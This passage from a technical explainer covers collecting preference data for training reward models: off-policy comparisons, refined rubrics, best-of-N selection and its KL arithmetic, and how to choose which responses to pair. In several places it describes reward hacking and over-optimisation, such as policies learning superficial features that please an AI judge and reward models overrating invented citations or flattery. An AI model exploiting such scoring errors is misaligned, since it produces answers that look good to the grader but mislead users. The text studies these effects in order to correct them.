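where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to response y. Each comparison therefore has to do two jobs: it conveys a preference, and it changes the probabilities of those two particular responses. If the policy would almost never write either of them, the second job may do little for what it does write. A separate reward model only has to learn the preference, so off-policy responses could suit it better than they suit DPO.

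### Off-policy comparisons for a reward model

A common compromise, described in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, is to mix existing off-policy data with a batch of on-policy responses generated before training starts or resumes. This avoids labeling new responses throughout training. Zhang and colleagues tested such a mix on a Bradley–Terry reward model, using 5,000 medical prompts.

The policy was Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base. It wrote two responses to each prompt for the on-policy set, and Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both responses for the off-policy set. GPT-4.1 labelled the comparisons, and the team fitted reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each set and to the two combined. They then trained the policy against each reward model and used GPT-4.1 to compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished "thinking" version of the same model.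 They also scored the policy's answers on HealthBench, which uses criteria curated by medical experts.

| Data for the reward model | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 on-policy comparisons | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| 5,000 comparisons of Gemini's responses | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both sets, 10,000 in all | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Replacing the policy's responses with better ones lowered both the win rate and the HealthBench score. Adding the better responses to the policy's own raised the win rate by nearly four points but didn't change the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the policy learned superficial features that appeal to an AI judge from the off-policy comparisons, rather than how to give better medical answers. The result fits that reading but doesn't prove it, because the combined set was twice as large as either of the others, and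 part of the higher win rate may come from quantity. GPT-4.1 also both labeled the comparisons and judged the win rate, so more labels could bring the policy closer to GPT-4.1's preferences, whether or not those preferences are superficial.

The test that Sun and colleagues propose would probably have led to the wrong choice of source here. Gemini 2.5 Pro would surely beat Qwen3-8B-Base on most medical prompts, so the test would have favored Gemini's responses, but the on-policy set gave the better result. Sun and colleagues' point about variety may explain this, since both responses in each off-policy pair came from Gemini. Similarly, both came from Llama in the Zephyr experiment, where a better but less varied source at first did no better than the policy's own responses.

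At a much larger scale, off-policy comparisons can produce a good Bradley–Terry reward model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them, over 5,000 times as many as in each of the medical sets. They did not try to match the responses to any particular policy. Their best model trained on that set, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across seven reward-model benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

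The reward model also worked as a training signal, which is the more relevant test. Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained two policies against their reward model and against earlier ones, then averaged the results on four chat benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B reached 40.9 with the new reward model and 34.4 with the best of the earlier ones. Qwen2.5-7B reached 52.3 and 49.0, respectively. They took the prompts for policy training from their own pool of preference data, so the reward model may already have seen comparisons on some of them.

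Size alone doesn't explain the success. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons brought no improvement over the small initial set. With curation (described in "Checking the quality of the comparisons"), an 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the best earlier open model on benchmarks after about 290,000 comparisons. That is far fewer than 26 million, though still nearly 60 times as many as in each medical set.

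The two results are compatible. When responses come from many sources, any one model's style appears in both preferred and rejected responses, so a reward model has to learn something else that predicts the labels. A few thousand comparisons from one stronger model don't prevent the reward model from relying on style. Zhang and colleagues accept that Bradley–Terry reward models generalise better with more numerous and varied comparisons, but point out that specialised fields such as healthcare often lack that much data.

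### Writing the difference down as a rubric

Their alternative keeps the stronger models' responses but uses a language model to write a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt based on them, rather than fitting a reward model to them.

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt alone and drafts the criteria, giving each a weight from 1 to 3.
2. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checks every candidate response against every criterion. A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all of them.
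3. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring responses, looks for what distinguishes them, and revises the rubric to capture the difference. It can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores all the candidates again with the revised rubric, and the process repeats with the new top two.

Each repetition concentrates on the best responses available, where errors do the most harm according to the tail theorem. The smaller model checks responses only against the criteria, so a stronger model's tone or layout doesn't count in its favor unless a criterion mentions it. But this also makes it hard to separate two excellent responses, since both may meet every criterion GPT-4.1 initially generated.

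One medical prompt describes a young girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two Gemini answers both diagnosed cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. After comparing them, GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer had recommended. It also made other changes to the rubric, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

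No annotator chooses a winner, and the instructions to GPT-4.1 don't specify which of the two responses is better. GPT-4.1 has to judge which differences are improvements, so any mistake it makes about what a good medical answer looks like can become a criterion. The checking can also fail. In the example, the first answer got full credit for linking the eye pain and the girl's use of decongestants to a sinus infection, but the answer as printed mentions neither. The paper may have shortened it.

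### What the rubrics achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on general-purpose, health and finance prompts, and varied the candidate responses that GPT-4.1 compared. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the "diverse" version, they drew 16 responses to each prompt from 16 leading models of the time.

They first checked on 1,000 prompts how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two responses. Pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B represented the high-score tail. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and measured its win rate against Qwen3-8B. One set of general-purpose prompts was picked by hand, and the other came from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots.

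| Rubric refined with | Accuracy on high-score pairs | Hand-picked prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No responses, prompt only | 40.3% | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

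The accuracy figures look worse than guessing because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. Some of the improvement from 40.3% to 49.2% may therefore come from fewer ties rather than better judgment, since a more detailed rubric produces fewer ties, and even breaking ties at random would get half of them right. On pairs from the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy started much higher and rose less, from 66.2% to 68.9% with four great pairs.

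Win rates rose in all three domains with each step down the table. The diverse rubrics trained the best policies, although they were slightly less accurate on high-score pairs than the other four-pair rubrics. With 1,000 prompts, that 1.3-point gap in accuracy could easily be chance. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the prompt-only or single-pair rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, the usual sign of over-optimisation. Policies trained with the diverse rubrics declined much later.

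GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The team chose this setup, following the simulated experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't obscure the effect of the candidates. The win rates therefore show that better candidates helped transfer GPT-4.1's preferences to the policy, but not whether people would share those preferences. Two benchmarks provide more independent evidence. Scores rose from 0.3004 with prompt-only rubrics to 0.3513 with the diverse ones on HealthBench, and from 0.2693 to 0.3018 on PRBench-Finance, a similar test for finance. However, both benchmarks also grade answers against rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on rubrics.

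The health results can be roughly compared with those of the Bradley–Terry reward models, since the policy, prompts and judge were the same. The diverse rubrics beat the reward model trained on both sets, with a win rate of 34.4% compared with 30.7% and a much higher HealthBench score. The prompt-only rubrics did worse than the on-policy reward model on both measures, so rubrics had an advantage only after GPT-4.1 had refined them on strong responses. This isn't a fair test of the two methods, however, because the diverse rubrics drew on 16 responses per prompt rather than two or four, and GPT-4.1-mini, which applied them, probably judges responses better than a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B.

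A simpler way to use a stronger model's responses is to fine-tune the policy on them. Doing this with two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses per prompt gave win rates of 35.9% on the hand-picked prompts and 25.8% on health, better than training with prompt-only rubrics and close to training with rubrics refined using one great pair. In finance the win rate was only 26.0%, well below the result for every rubric.

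Rubrics also take more work to use than a reward model. Each training prompt needs its own, and a language model has to apply it to every response the policy writes. A training run with 5,000 prompts, 16 responses to each and two passes through the data needs 160,000 gradings. The method also requires someone to be able to state what makes one response better. Zhang and colleagues picked the general-purpose prompts by hand, leaving out creative writing and keeping questions with an objectively better answer. The LMArena results suggest that the method also helps with everyday requests, but the gain there was smaller, from 29.7% to 35.1%.

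## Best-of-N sampling and what it does to the data

Whichever model writes the responses, developers can get better ones from it by drawing more than they need and keeping the best. Best-of-N sampling does this with a reward model trained on earlier comparisons:

1. Draw N responses to a prompt from the base distribution, which is whatever the model writes before any selection.
2. Score all N with the reward model.
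3. Keep the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

To make a comparison, a developer can run best-of-N sampling twice and show the annotator both winners. With N = 16, each label requires 32 responses. A developer can also pair the best candidate with a random one or the worst, as described in "Choosing which two responses to compare".

Only the order of the scores affects which response best-of-N sampling selects, so the narrow spread that slowed reinforcement learning in Razin and colleagues' work makes no difference here.

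### Three methods called rejection sampling

Many papers call best-of-N sampling "rejection sampling", but they use the name for three different methods.

Bai and colleagues use best-of-N sampling to collect comparisons. Annotators chatted with a system that drew several responses at each turn, most often 16, and showed only the one the reward model scored highest. The annotators then judged these responses, so the reward model could learn from human judgments of its own selections.

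Other teams fine-tune the policy on the winners. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests two such methods. RAFT trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response to each prompt. ReST rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and trains it to imitate every response above a threshold (0.7 in the paper's tests). No annotator sees these responses, so the reward model learns nothing new, and the policy learns to copy any bad response that the reward model scores too highly.

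The third method, statistical rejection sampling, comes from statistics, where it is a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The target here is the optimal policy for a given β. The starting model writes candidates, and the procedure accepts each one with probability

e^((r − r_max)/β)

where r is the candidate's score and r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. With β = 0.5, a candidate that scores 0.1 below the best has an 82% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 1.0 below has a 14% chance. As β approaches zero, only the top candidate survives, which is best-of-N sampling. With a very large β, almost every candidate survives, which is the same as not selecting at all. β therefore expresses how much the developer trusts the reward model.

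Liu and colleagues at Google used this rule to build training pairs for a policy, in a method called RSO. For each prompt, the starting model generated 64 candidates and the rule selected eight. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of these, and the team trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the pairs with the DPO loss. When summarizing Reddit posts, the policy beat the reference summaries 71.9% of the time according to an AI judge, compared with 69.0% when the pairs came from unselected samples and 53.8% with RAFT. Human raters comparing three policies chose the RSO policy's summary 48% of the time, against 10% for the policy trained on unselected samples and 21% for one trained directly on the original human comparisons. On dialogue, the AI judge found a smaller advantage over unselected samples, 41.0% against 39.6%.

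The paper also tests β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the best results. It objects to strict best-of-N selection because that method relies too heavily on the reward model. This objection can't fully explain the result, because the same reward model selected the candidates and measured the results. Perhaps the eight top-scoring candidates were too similar for the policy to learn much from them.

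### What a perfect selector would do

The effect on the data is easiest to work out for a reward model that ranks every response correctly. Let u be a response's quality percentile under the base distribution, from 0 to 1. The winner falls below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

density = N × u^(N−1)

This distribution has a mean of N/(N+1). With N = 16, responses at the very top are 16 times as common among winners as among plain samples, while responses at the median are about 1/2,000 as common.

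The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average logarithm of that density over the winners:

KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The second step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/N over the winners.

| N | Winner's mean percentile | KL (nats) | Winners in the top 10% | Pairs of winners both in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 34% | 12% |
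| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 81% | 66% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

In a batch of 5,000 comparisons, using independent best-of-16 winners would raise the number of pairs with both responses in the top 10% from about 50 to about 3,300.

Best-of-N winners are also closer in quality than ordinary samples. If quality follows a bell curve, two ordinary samples differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, and two best-of-16 winners by only 0.61. It would therefore take more than three times as many labels to determine which of two typical winners is better.

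The KL formula assumes that the candidates are all different. If a model has only two possible answers to a question and writes them equally often, the better one wins almost every time with N = 16. The divergence is then about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, rather than 1.84. The formula is therefore an upper bound in general. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves another bound that takes repeated answers into account:

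KL ≤ average of ln((1 − (1 − p)^N) / p)

Here p is the probability that the base distribution produces the winning response, and the average is over winning responses. In the two-answer example, this gives the correct 0.69. The simpler formula is close to exact for long answers, because any exact text is very unlikely. Some papers use just ln N, which is even larger. For example, Bai and colleagues give 4.2 nats for N = 64, rather than 3.17.

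### A preview of the trained policy

Best-of-N sampling can roughly show what a policy would write if a developer trained it against the same reward model. Under the assumptions of the tail theorem, the optimal policy with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats and best-of-16 both have a win rate of 0.941 against the base distribution. A developer can therefore inspect and label best-of-N responses before doing any reinforcement learning.

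Reinforcement learning follows the formula less closely in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. They explain that best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, whereas each reinforcement-learning step builds on the one before.

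This also limits which scoring errors best-of-N can reveal. In the first section's example, the base model wrote the kind of overrated response that came to dominate the policy's output only once in 10,000 tries. A set of 16 candidates has only a 0.16% chance of including such a response. Best-of-N winners therefore can't replace comparisons of the trained policy's own responses.

### What an imperfect selector does

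A real selector makes mistakes, and best-of-N sampling picks out responses that benefit from them. As an illustration, suppose that true quality and the reward model's score both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6. Such a reward model orders a random pair correctly about 70% of the time, which is close to the accuracies that Bai and colleagues measured. In units of standard deviations, its score is

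score = 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × error

where the error is independent of quality. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's true quality is only 0.6 times that, or 1.06 standard deviations above the mean, while its error is 0.8 times that, or 1.41. In other words, the typical winner is more unusual for how much the reward model overrates it than for how good it is.

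| N | Quality gain, perfect selector | Quality gain, correlation 0.6 | Pairs both in the top 10%, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 16% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 31% |

Even this selector makes pairs of very good responses about 16 times as common at N = 16. But about one in nine selected responses is worse than the base model's median response, despite scoring highest among the 16 samples.

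Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive the general rule behind these figures. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the winner's expected advantage in score divides between the two in proportion to their variances. In the example, the variances are 0.36 and 0.64, so only 36% of the advantage reflects true quality. Under this rule, a higher score always means higher expected quality. True quality eventually fell in their experiments, so the reward models' errors must not have fit the rule's assumptions. They attribute this mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

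One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model with 12 million parameters selected the answers, and the gold model also scored them.

| N | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer was selected at N = 10, but at larger N the small model scored worse answers higher. The gold model also mistakenly scored the "pothole" answer above the "sponge" answer. Results on a single question are noisy, and the over-optimisation pattern is much clearer in averages over many questions.

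### Why the selector's mistakes are worth labelling

When best-of-N sampling selects a response because the reward model overrates it, that is a failure for someone who wants the best answer but useful to someone collecting comparisons. Comparisons that include the response can help correct the reward model where correction matters most, because reinforcement learning will raise the probability of whatever scores highest.

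If a model invented a convincing citation in one of every 1,000 responses, and the reward model always gave those responses top scores, annotators would see about ten invented citations among 10,000 plain samples and about 160 among 10,000 best-of-16 winners. When such a response is paired with an honest one and the annotator prefers the honest one, the label contradicts the reward model's prediction. The Bradley–Terry loss then makes a larger correction if the reward model had scored the response with the invented citation much higher than the honest one.

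The example with a correlation of 0.6 shows a similar effect across the whole batch. The reward model's scores for two best-of-16 winners differ by only 0.61 standard deviations on average, but their true qualities differ by 0.97, not much less than the 1.13 between two plain samples. The same reward model orders only about 62% of these pairs correctly, compared with 70% of plain pairs. Annotators can still often see a difference, so their labels add information that the reward model lacked. The section "Checking the quality of the comparisons" explains how to test whether retraining on such labels improves the scoring of top responses.

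Some mistakes stay hidden, however. For example, if the reward model scores flattery so highly that both winners flatter the user equally, the label gives no information about flattery.

Best-of-N also filters out good responses that the reward model underrates. A response with a median score is about 2,000 times rarer among best-of-16 winners than among plain samples, however good it is. Annotators would rarely see an honest admission of not knowing, like the one the reward model penalized in the US elections test. Including some plain samples in the batch gives annotators a chance to find such responses.

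### How large N can usefully be

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known answer in 2022. They found that the average gold score of best-of-N winners followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" models the gold score under best-of-N sampling as d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and a gold score of zero is the starting policy's average. The gold score rises at first, peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), and then falls. The formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6 nats, and it predicted the results of a new experiment well up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

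With made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score under this law peaks at d = 2.5, or N ≈ 1,400. Among ordinary values of N, best-of-4 achieves 54% of the peak gain, best-of-16 achieves 79%, and best-of-64 achieves 92%. With a worse reward model, the peak could come at a much smaller N.

How well selection works also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Gao and his colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did. A developer with only a few hundred comparisons would therefore gain little from selecting with a reward model trained on them. The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean formula for how a and b change with the amount of data.

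Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a scaling law for the peak gold score in best-of-N sampling. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the N that gave the highest gold score for each reward model. The gain at that peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

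Their theory also shows that the gain can't grow faster than the square root of the KL divergence or of a term close to the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, their upper and lower bounds suggest that four times as many comparisons can support an N roughly two to four times as large.

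The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and plain ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to tell them apart. The square root fit better for the larger models when the labels had no noise. Aouad and colleagues increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts.

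A more important limitation for data collection is the theory's assumption that developers choose pairs without any information about quality. Best-of-N winners break that assumption because an earlier reward model has already picked them. Comparisons of winners might therefore improve a reward model faster than Aouad and colleagues' law predicts. Their experiments didn't test this, and they leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work.

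### What human raters preferred

Both scaling studies used a gold model in place of people, but Bai and colleagues used human ratings to compare best-of-N systems with N = 1, 4, 16 and 64. A 52-billion-parameter language model wrote the candidates, and a reward model of the same size, trained only on helpfulness comparisons, picked the best one. Crowdworkers chatted with two systems at once and chose the better response at each turn. The team converted these choices to Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A system with a 100-point lead has its response chosen about 64% of the time.

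Higher values of N clearly did better, up to 64. For that reward model, any decline from over-optimisation must therefore have started above 64 or been too small to reverse the gains. In a very rough comparison, the later RLHF-trained models did about as well as best-of-64 or better. The two sets of ratings came from different stages of the project, with different data and settings, so we can't tell from them exactly how much reinforcement learning added.

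### Computation and waiting time

Best-of-N multiplies the number of responses the model has to write by N. For 5,000 pairs of independent best-of-16 winners, that means 160,000 responses instead of 10,000, and the reward model has to score them all. Going from 16 to 64 candidates quadruples the number of responses to write and score, but in the example with a correlation of 0.6, it adds only 0.35 standard deviations of quality, a third of the gain from the first 16.

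This can still save money when labels are expensive. Suppose a label costs $1 and a response costs a tenth of a cent to write and score. With plain samples, finding one pair with both responses in the top 10% takes about 100 labels and costs about $100. With best-of-16 and the imperfect selector, it takes about six labels and costs about $6.50. With best-of-64, the cost falls to about $3.60. If an AI model labels the comparisons for a fraction of a cent each, the extra responses become the main expense, and the savings shrink or disappear.

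Annotators also wait longer with best-of-N sampling, because the system can't show anything until it has generated and scored every candidate, whereas a chatbot normally shows its answer as it writes. When Bai and colleagues compared a best-of-N system with an ordinary one, they held back both responses until both were complete, so that speed wouldn't influence the choice. Crowdworkers told them that conversations with the best-of-N systems were slower, and the team raised their pay to compensate.

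Developers can avoid the delay by generating the responses in advance if they already have the prompts. In a live conversation, this works only for the opening message, because the annotator writes each later prompt during the conversation. Generating the candidates in parallel shortens the wait, but the annotator still has to wait for the slowest one.

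## Choosing which two responses to compare

After a model generates N candidate responses to a prompt, the developer chooses two to compare. The developer can pair the highest-scoring candidate with a random one, the lowest-scoring one or the runner-up, or can pick the two responses for which the current reward model's predictions are least certain.

The table compares five kinds of pair, assuming a selector that ranks every candidate correctly. Quality is again a percentile under the base distribution.

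| Pair | Responses written | Average gap in quality | Both in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random samples | 2 | 33 points | 1% |
| Best of 16 and a random other | 16 | 47 points | 5% |
| Best and worst of 16 | 16 | 88 points | almost never |
| Best two of 16 | 16 | 6 points | 49% |
| Two separate best-of-16 winners | 32 | 6 points | 66% |

Only pairs of top candidates supply many comparisons from the high-score tail, but annotators will often disagree about such close pairs. Taking the best two of 32 candidates is a more efficient way to get these pairs than taking two separate winners. It requires the same number of responses, and 84% of the time both candidates are in the top 10%, though their average gap is only 3 points.

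### What scores the pairs teach

In Bai and colleagues' project, annotators compared the responses after they were selected. Many developers skip this step and record the top-ranked candidate as the preferred response, since the person or AI model that ranked the candidates has already judged it better. The labels then depend partly on how the developer built the pairs, which changes what the scores mean.

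Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which scores the Bradley–Terry loss favours for best-of-N data. They assume that each response has a true reward, that there are no ties, and that the judge always finds the best candidate. Their clearest results are for best-versus-independent pairs, in which the rejected response is a fresh sample rather than one of the other candidates. The best candidate is labelled as preferred even when the fresh sample is better, which happens on average in one of every N + 1 pairs.

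Because the two responses are independent, the dataset contains "A preferred to B" in proportion to A's share of winners times B's share of fresh samples. It contains "B preferred to A" in proportion to B's share of winners times A's share of fresh samples. The best-fitting margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, so each response gets the score

score = ln(share of winners / share of fresh samples) + constant

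If quality is continuous, a response at percentile u has density N × u^(N−1) among winners and density 1 among fresh samples. The margin between responses at percentiles u and v is then

margin = (N − 1) × ln(u/v)

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N, the margin becomes (N − 1) × [ln(u/(1 − u)) − ln(v/(1 − v))]. The table gives examples of both.

| N | 0.9 over 0.5, best versus independent | 0.99 over 0.9, best versus independent | 0.9 over 0.5, best versus separate worst |
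|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.29 | 6.59 |
| 16 | 8.82 | 1.43 | 32.96 |

Under both schemes, the reward model learns the correct order, but the margin no longer measures how reliably people choose one response over the other. Raising N from 2 to 16 multiplies every margin by 15, even though no one's preferences change. Best-of-N sampling would select the same responses with either reward model. In reinforcement learning, however, multiplying the margins by 15 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 15, so a developer who changes N should also retune β.

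A reward model trained on best-versus-independent pairs also learns relatively small margins between top responses. The margin between responses at the 99th and 90th percentiles is only a sixth of the margin between the 90th percentile and the median.

### When both responses come from the same set

Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates as the preferred one, either picking at random or choosing the worst. With an ideal judge, the preferred response is always the better of the two. No finite scores then minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, as with human edits that always count as better, so the learned scores depend on the limits of the reward model.

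Pukdee and colleagues prove that the independent versions are still a reasonable guide when N is large. For reward models with bounded scores, the average squared difference in margins is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for best-versus-random pairs and shrinks exponentially with N for best-versus-worst pairs. The constants are unknown, so the formulas may be far off at N = 2 or N = 4.

The exact scores, the guarantee of correct order and the steady growth of margins with N therefore hold only when the rejected responses are drawn independently. So do their results on connectivity and accuracy.

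### Why a larger N both helps and hurts

Large margins are easier to learn because the reward model can make a bigger error before it puts two responses in the wrong order. An error of 0.6 can reverse the order if the target margin is 0.59, but not if the margin is 8.82.

A larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. Both responses in a best-versus-independent pair fall below the median only if all N candidates and the fresh sample do, which has probability 0.5^(N+1). The share of such pairs falls from 12.5% at N = 2 to 3.1% at N = 4 and 0.0008% at N = 16. A dataset of 100,000 pairs at N = 16 would contain about one such pair. Poor responses still appear as rejected responses, but almost always against a good response, so the data contains hardly any direct evidence about which of two poor responses is better.

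Connectivity describes how well the pairs compared in training cover the score differences that matter at test time. To define it, take any two reward models, f and g, that training could produce, and measure how much their margins disagree:

connectivity = smallest value of [average of (margin_f − margin_g)² over training pairs] ÷ [the same average over test pairs]

When connectivity is 0.01, two reward models can almost agree on the training pairs while their squared disagreement is 100 times as large on the test pairs.

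Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity and found that it fell as N grew. Their proof is less conclusive, because the upper limit it sets on connectivity includes a term that doesn't shrink with N. They also derive a minimum accuracy for best-versus-independent data, with an error term proportional to

1 / (N² × connectivity)

Doubling N therefore reduces this term as long as connectivity falls by less than a factor of four. More comparisons also shrink the error term, including the part due to low connectivity, so the formula doesn't show that N should be smaller for a bigger dataset. The argument for that depends on diminishing returns and on experiments.

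### Choosing N to fit the budget

In the first experiment, Pukdee and colleagues used synthetic data with 16 prompts, 16 possible responses to each, and a small neural network that defined the true reward. Reward models trained on few best-versus-independent comparisons were more accurate when N was larger. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. But there were only 1,920 possible pairs, so the largest dataset covered them far more densely than any collection of real text could.

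The second experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the responses, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model stood in for true quality. Larger N again helped when there were few comparisons. With more comparisons, N = 2 matched larger N but never did better. Training on 2,048 best-versus-random pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, though the larger dataset needed half as many responses, 16,384 instead of 32,768. Best-versus-worst pairs did better than best-versus-random when data was scarce and about equally well when it was plentiful.

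They advise using a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more pairs when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main expense. The broad pattern was the same when the responses came from three other models, though results on small datasets were noisier.

Whether a large N saves labelling depends on who picks the best candidate. Finding the best of 16 in a knockout tournament takes 15 pairwise comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues write that an annotator needs at most log₂ N comparisons, which would be four for N = 16, but four is the number of rounds. If people made all 15 comparisons for each of the 2,048 pairs, they would make 30,720 judgments, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary comparisons.

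A large N therefore saves human effort only if annotators can spot the best candidate at a glance, as they sometimes can with images, or if a reward model selects it. The theory assumes a judge that makes no errors, but a reward model makes the selection errors described in the previous section.

### Changing the mix of candidates

Developers can also raise particular margins by changing which candidates the model writes or keeps. In best-versus-independent data, the margin between two responses grows with the share of the base distribution that lies between them, which Pukdee and colleagues call the between mass. If a harmful response is at the 20th percentile and an acceptable one is at the 40th, the margin at N = 4 is 3 × ln 2, or 2.1. If the developer changes the mix so that the acceptable response moves to the 60th percentile and the harmful one stays at the 20th, the margin rises to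 3.3.

The best mix therefore depends on which distinctions matter for the task. For safety, they recommend many mediocre but not dangerous responses, to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. For reasoning, they recommend many nearly correct solutions, and for general use, an even spread from middling to very good.

To test this, they took a band covering 30 percentile points of the score range and either raised its share of the candidates from 30% to about 68% or cut it to about 8%. They then trained reward models on 512 best-versus-random pairs at N = 4 and averaged the results over ten runs.

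| Task | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More responses from the bottom 30% | More from the top 30%, or fewer from the bottom 30% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Fewer from the middle | More from the top 30% |
| General requests (UltraFeedback) | Fewer from the middle and upper ranges | More from the lower middle, the middle or the top 30% |

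Adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy on all three tasks. The safety result fits the advice best, since accuracy rose with more low-scoring responses and fell with fewer. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the advice was to include many nearly correct solutions, yet removing responses from the middle of the range raised accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the model's answers were already strong, so its middling answers scored about as high as the correct answers in the test. That may be right, but the theory could also have explained the opposite result if the test pairs had fallen elsewhere in the score range.

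The mathematics test also relied on the reward model that supplied the training labels. That model often scored wrong answers above right ones, so the team kept only test pairs in which the right answer scored at least 2 points higher. The test therefore excluded the pairs on which the reward model was most clearly mistaken.

The tail theorem concerns a heavily optimised policy, so these results don't contradict it. The experiments measured accuracy on fixed sets of test pairs, many of which involved ordinary or bad responses, and didn't train a policy. A fairer test of the tail argument would measure accuracy on pairs of very good responses, or the quality of a policy trained against each reward model.

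But the results are evidence against filling a dataset with excellent responses. The safety experiment suggests that comparisons that include low-scoring responses teach a reward model not to give bad responses top scores. For a safety filter, telling harmful responses from acceptable ones may matter more than ranking the best ones.

### Pairs with a wide gap

Best-versus-worst pairs have a wide enough gap that a reward model can often label them without human help. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, did this in four steps:

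1. They trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons.
2. For each prompt in the other half, the policy wrote 64 responses.
3. The preference model ran a tournament to find the best and worst of the 64.
4. They trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human comparisons and best-versus-worst pairs.

Accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose by up to about 2.3%. In earlier work cited for comparison, doubling the training data added about 1%. Gains were larger when the original preference model was better.

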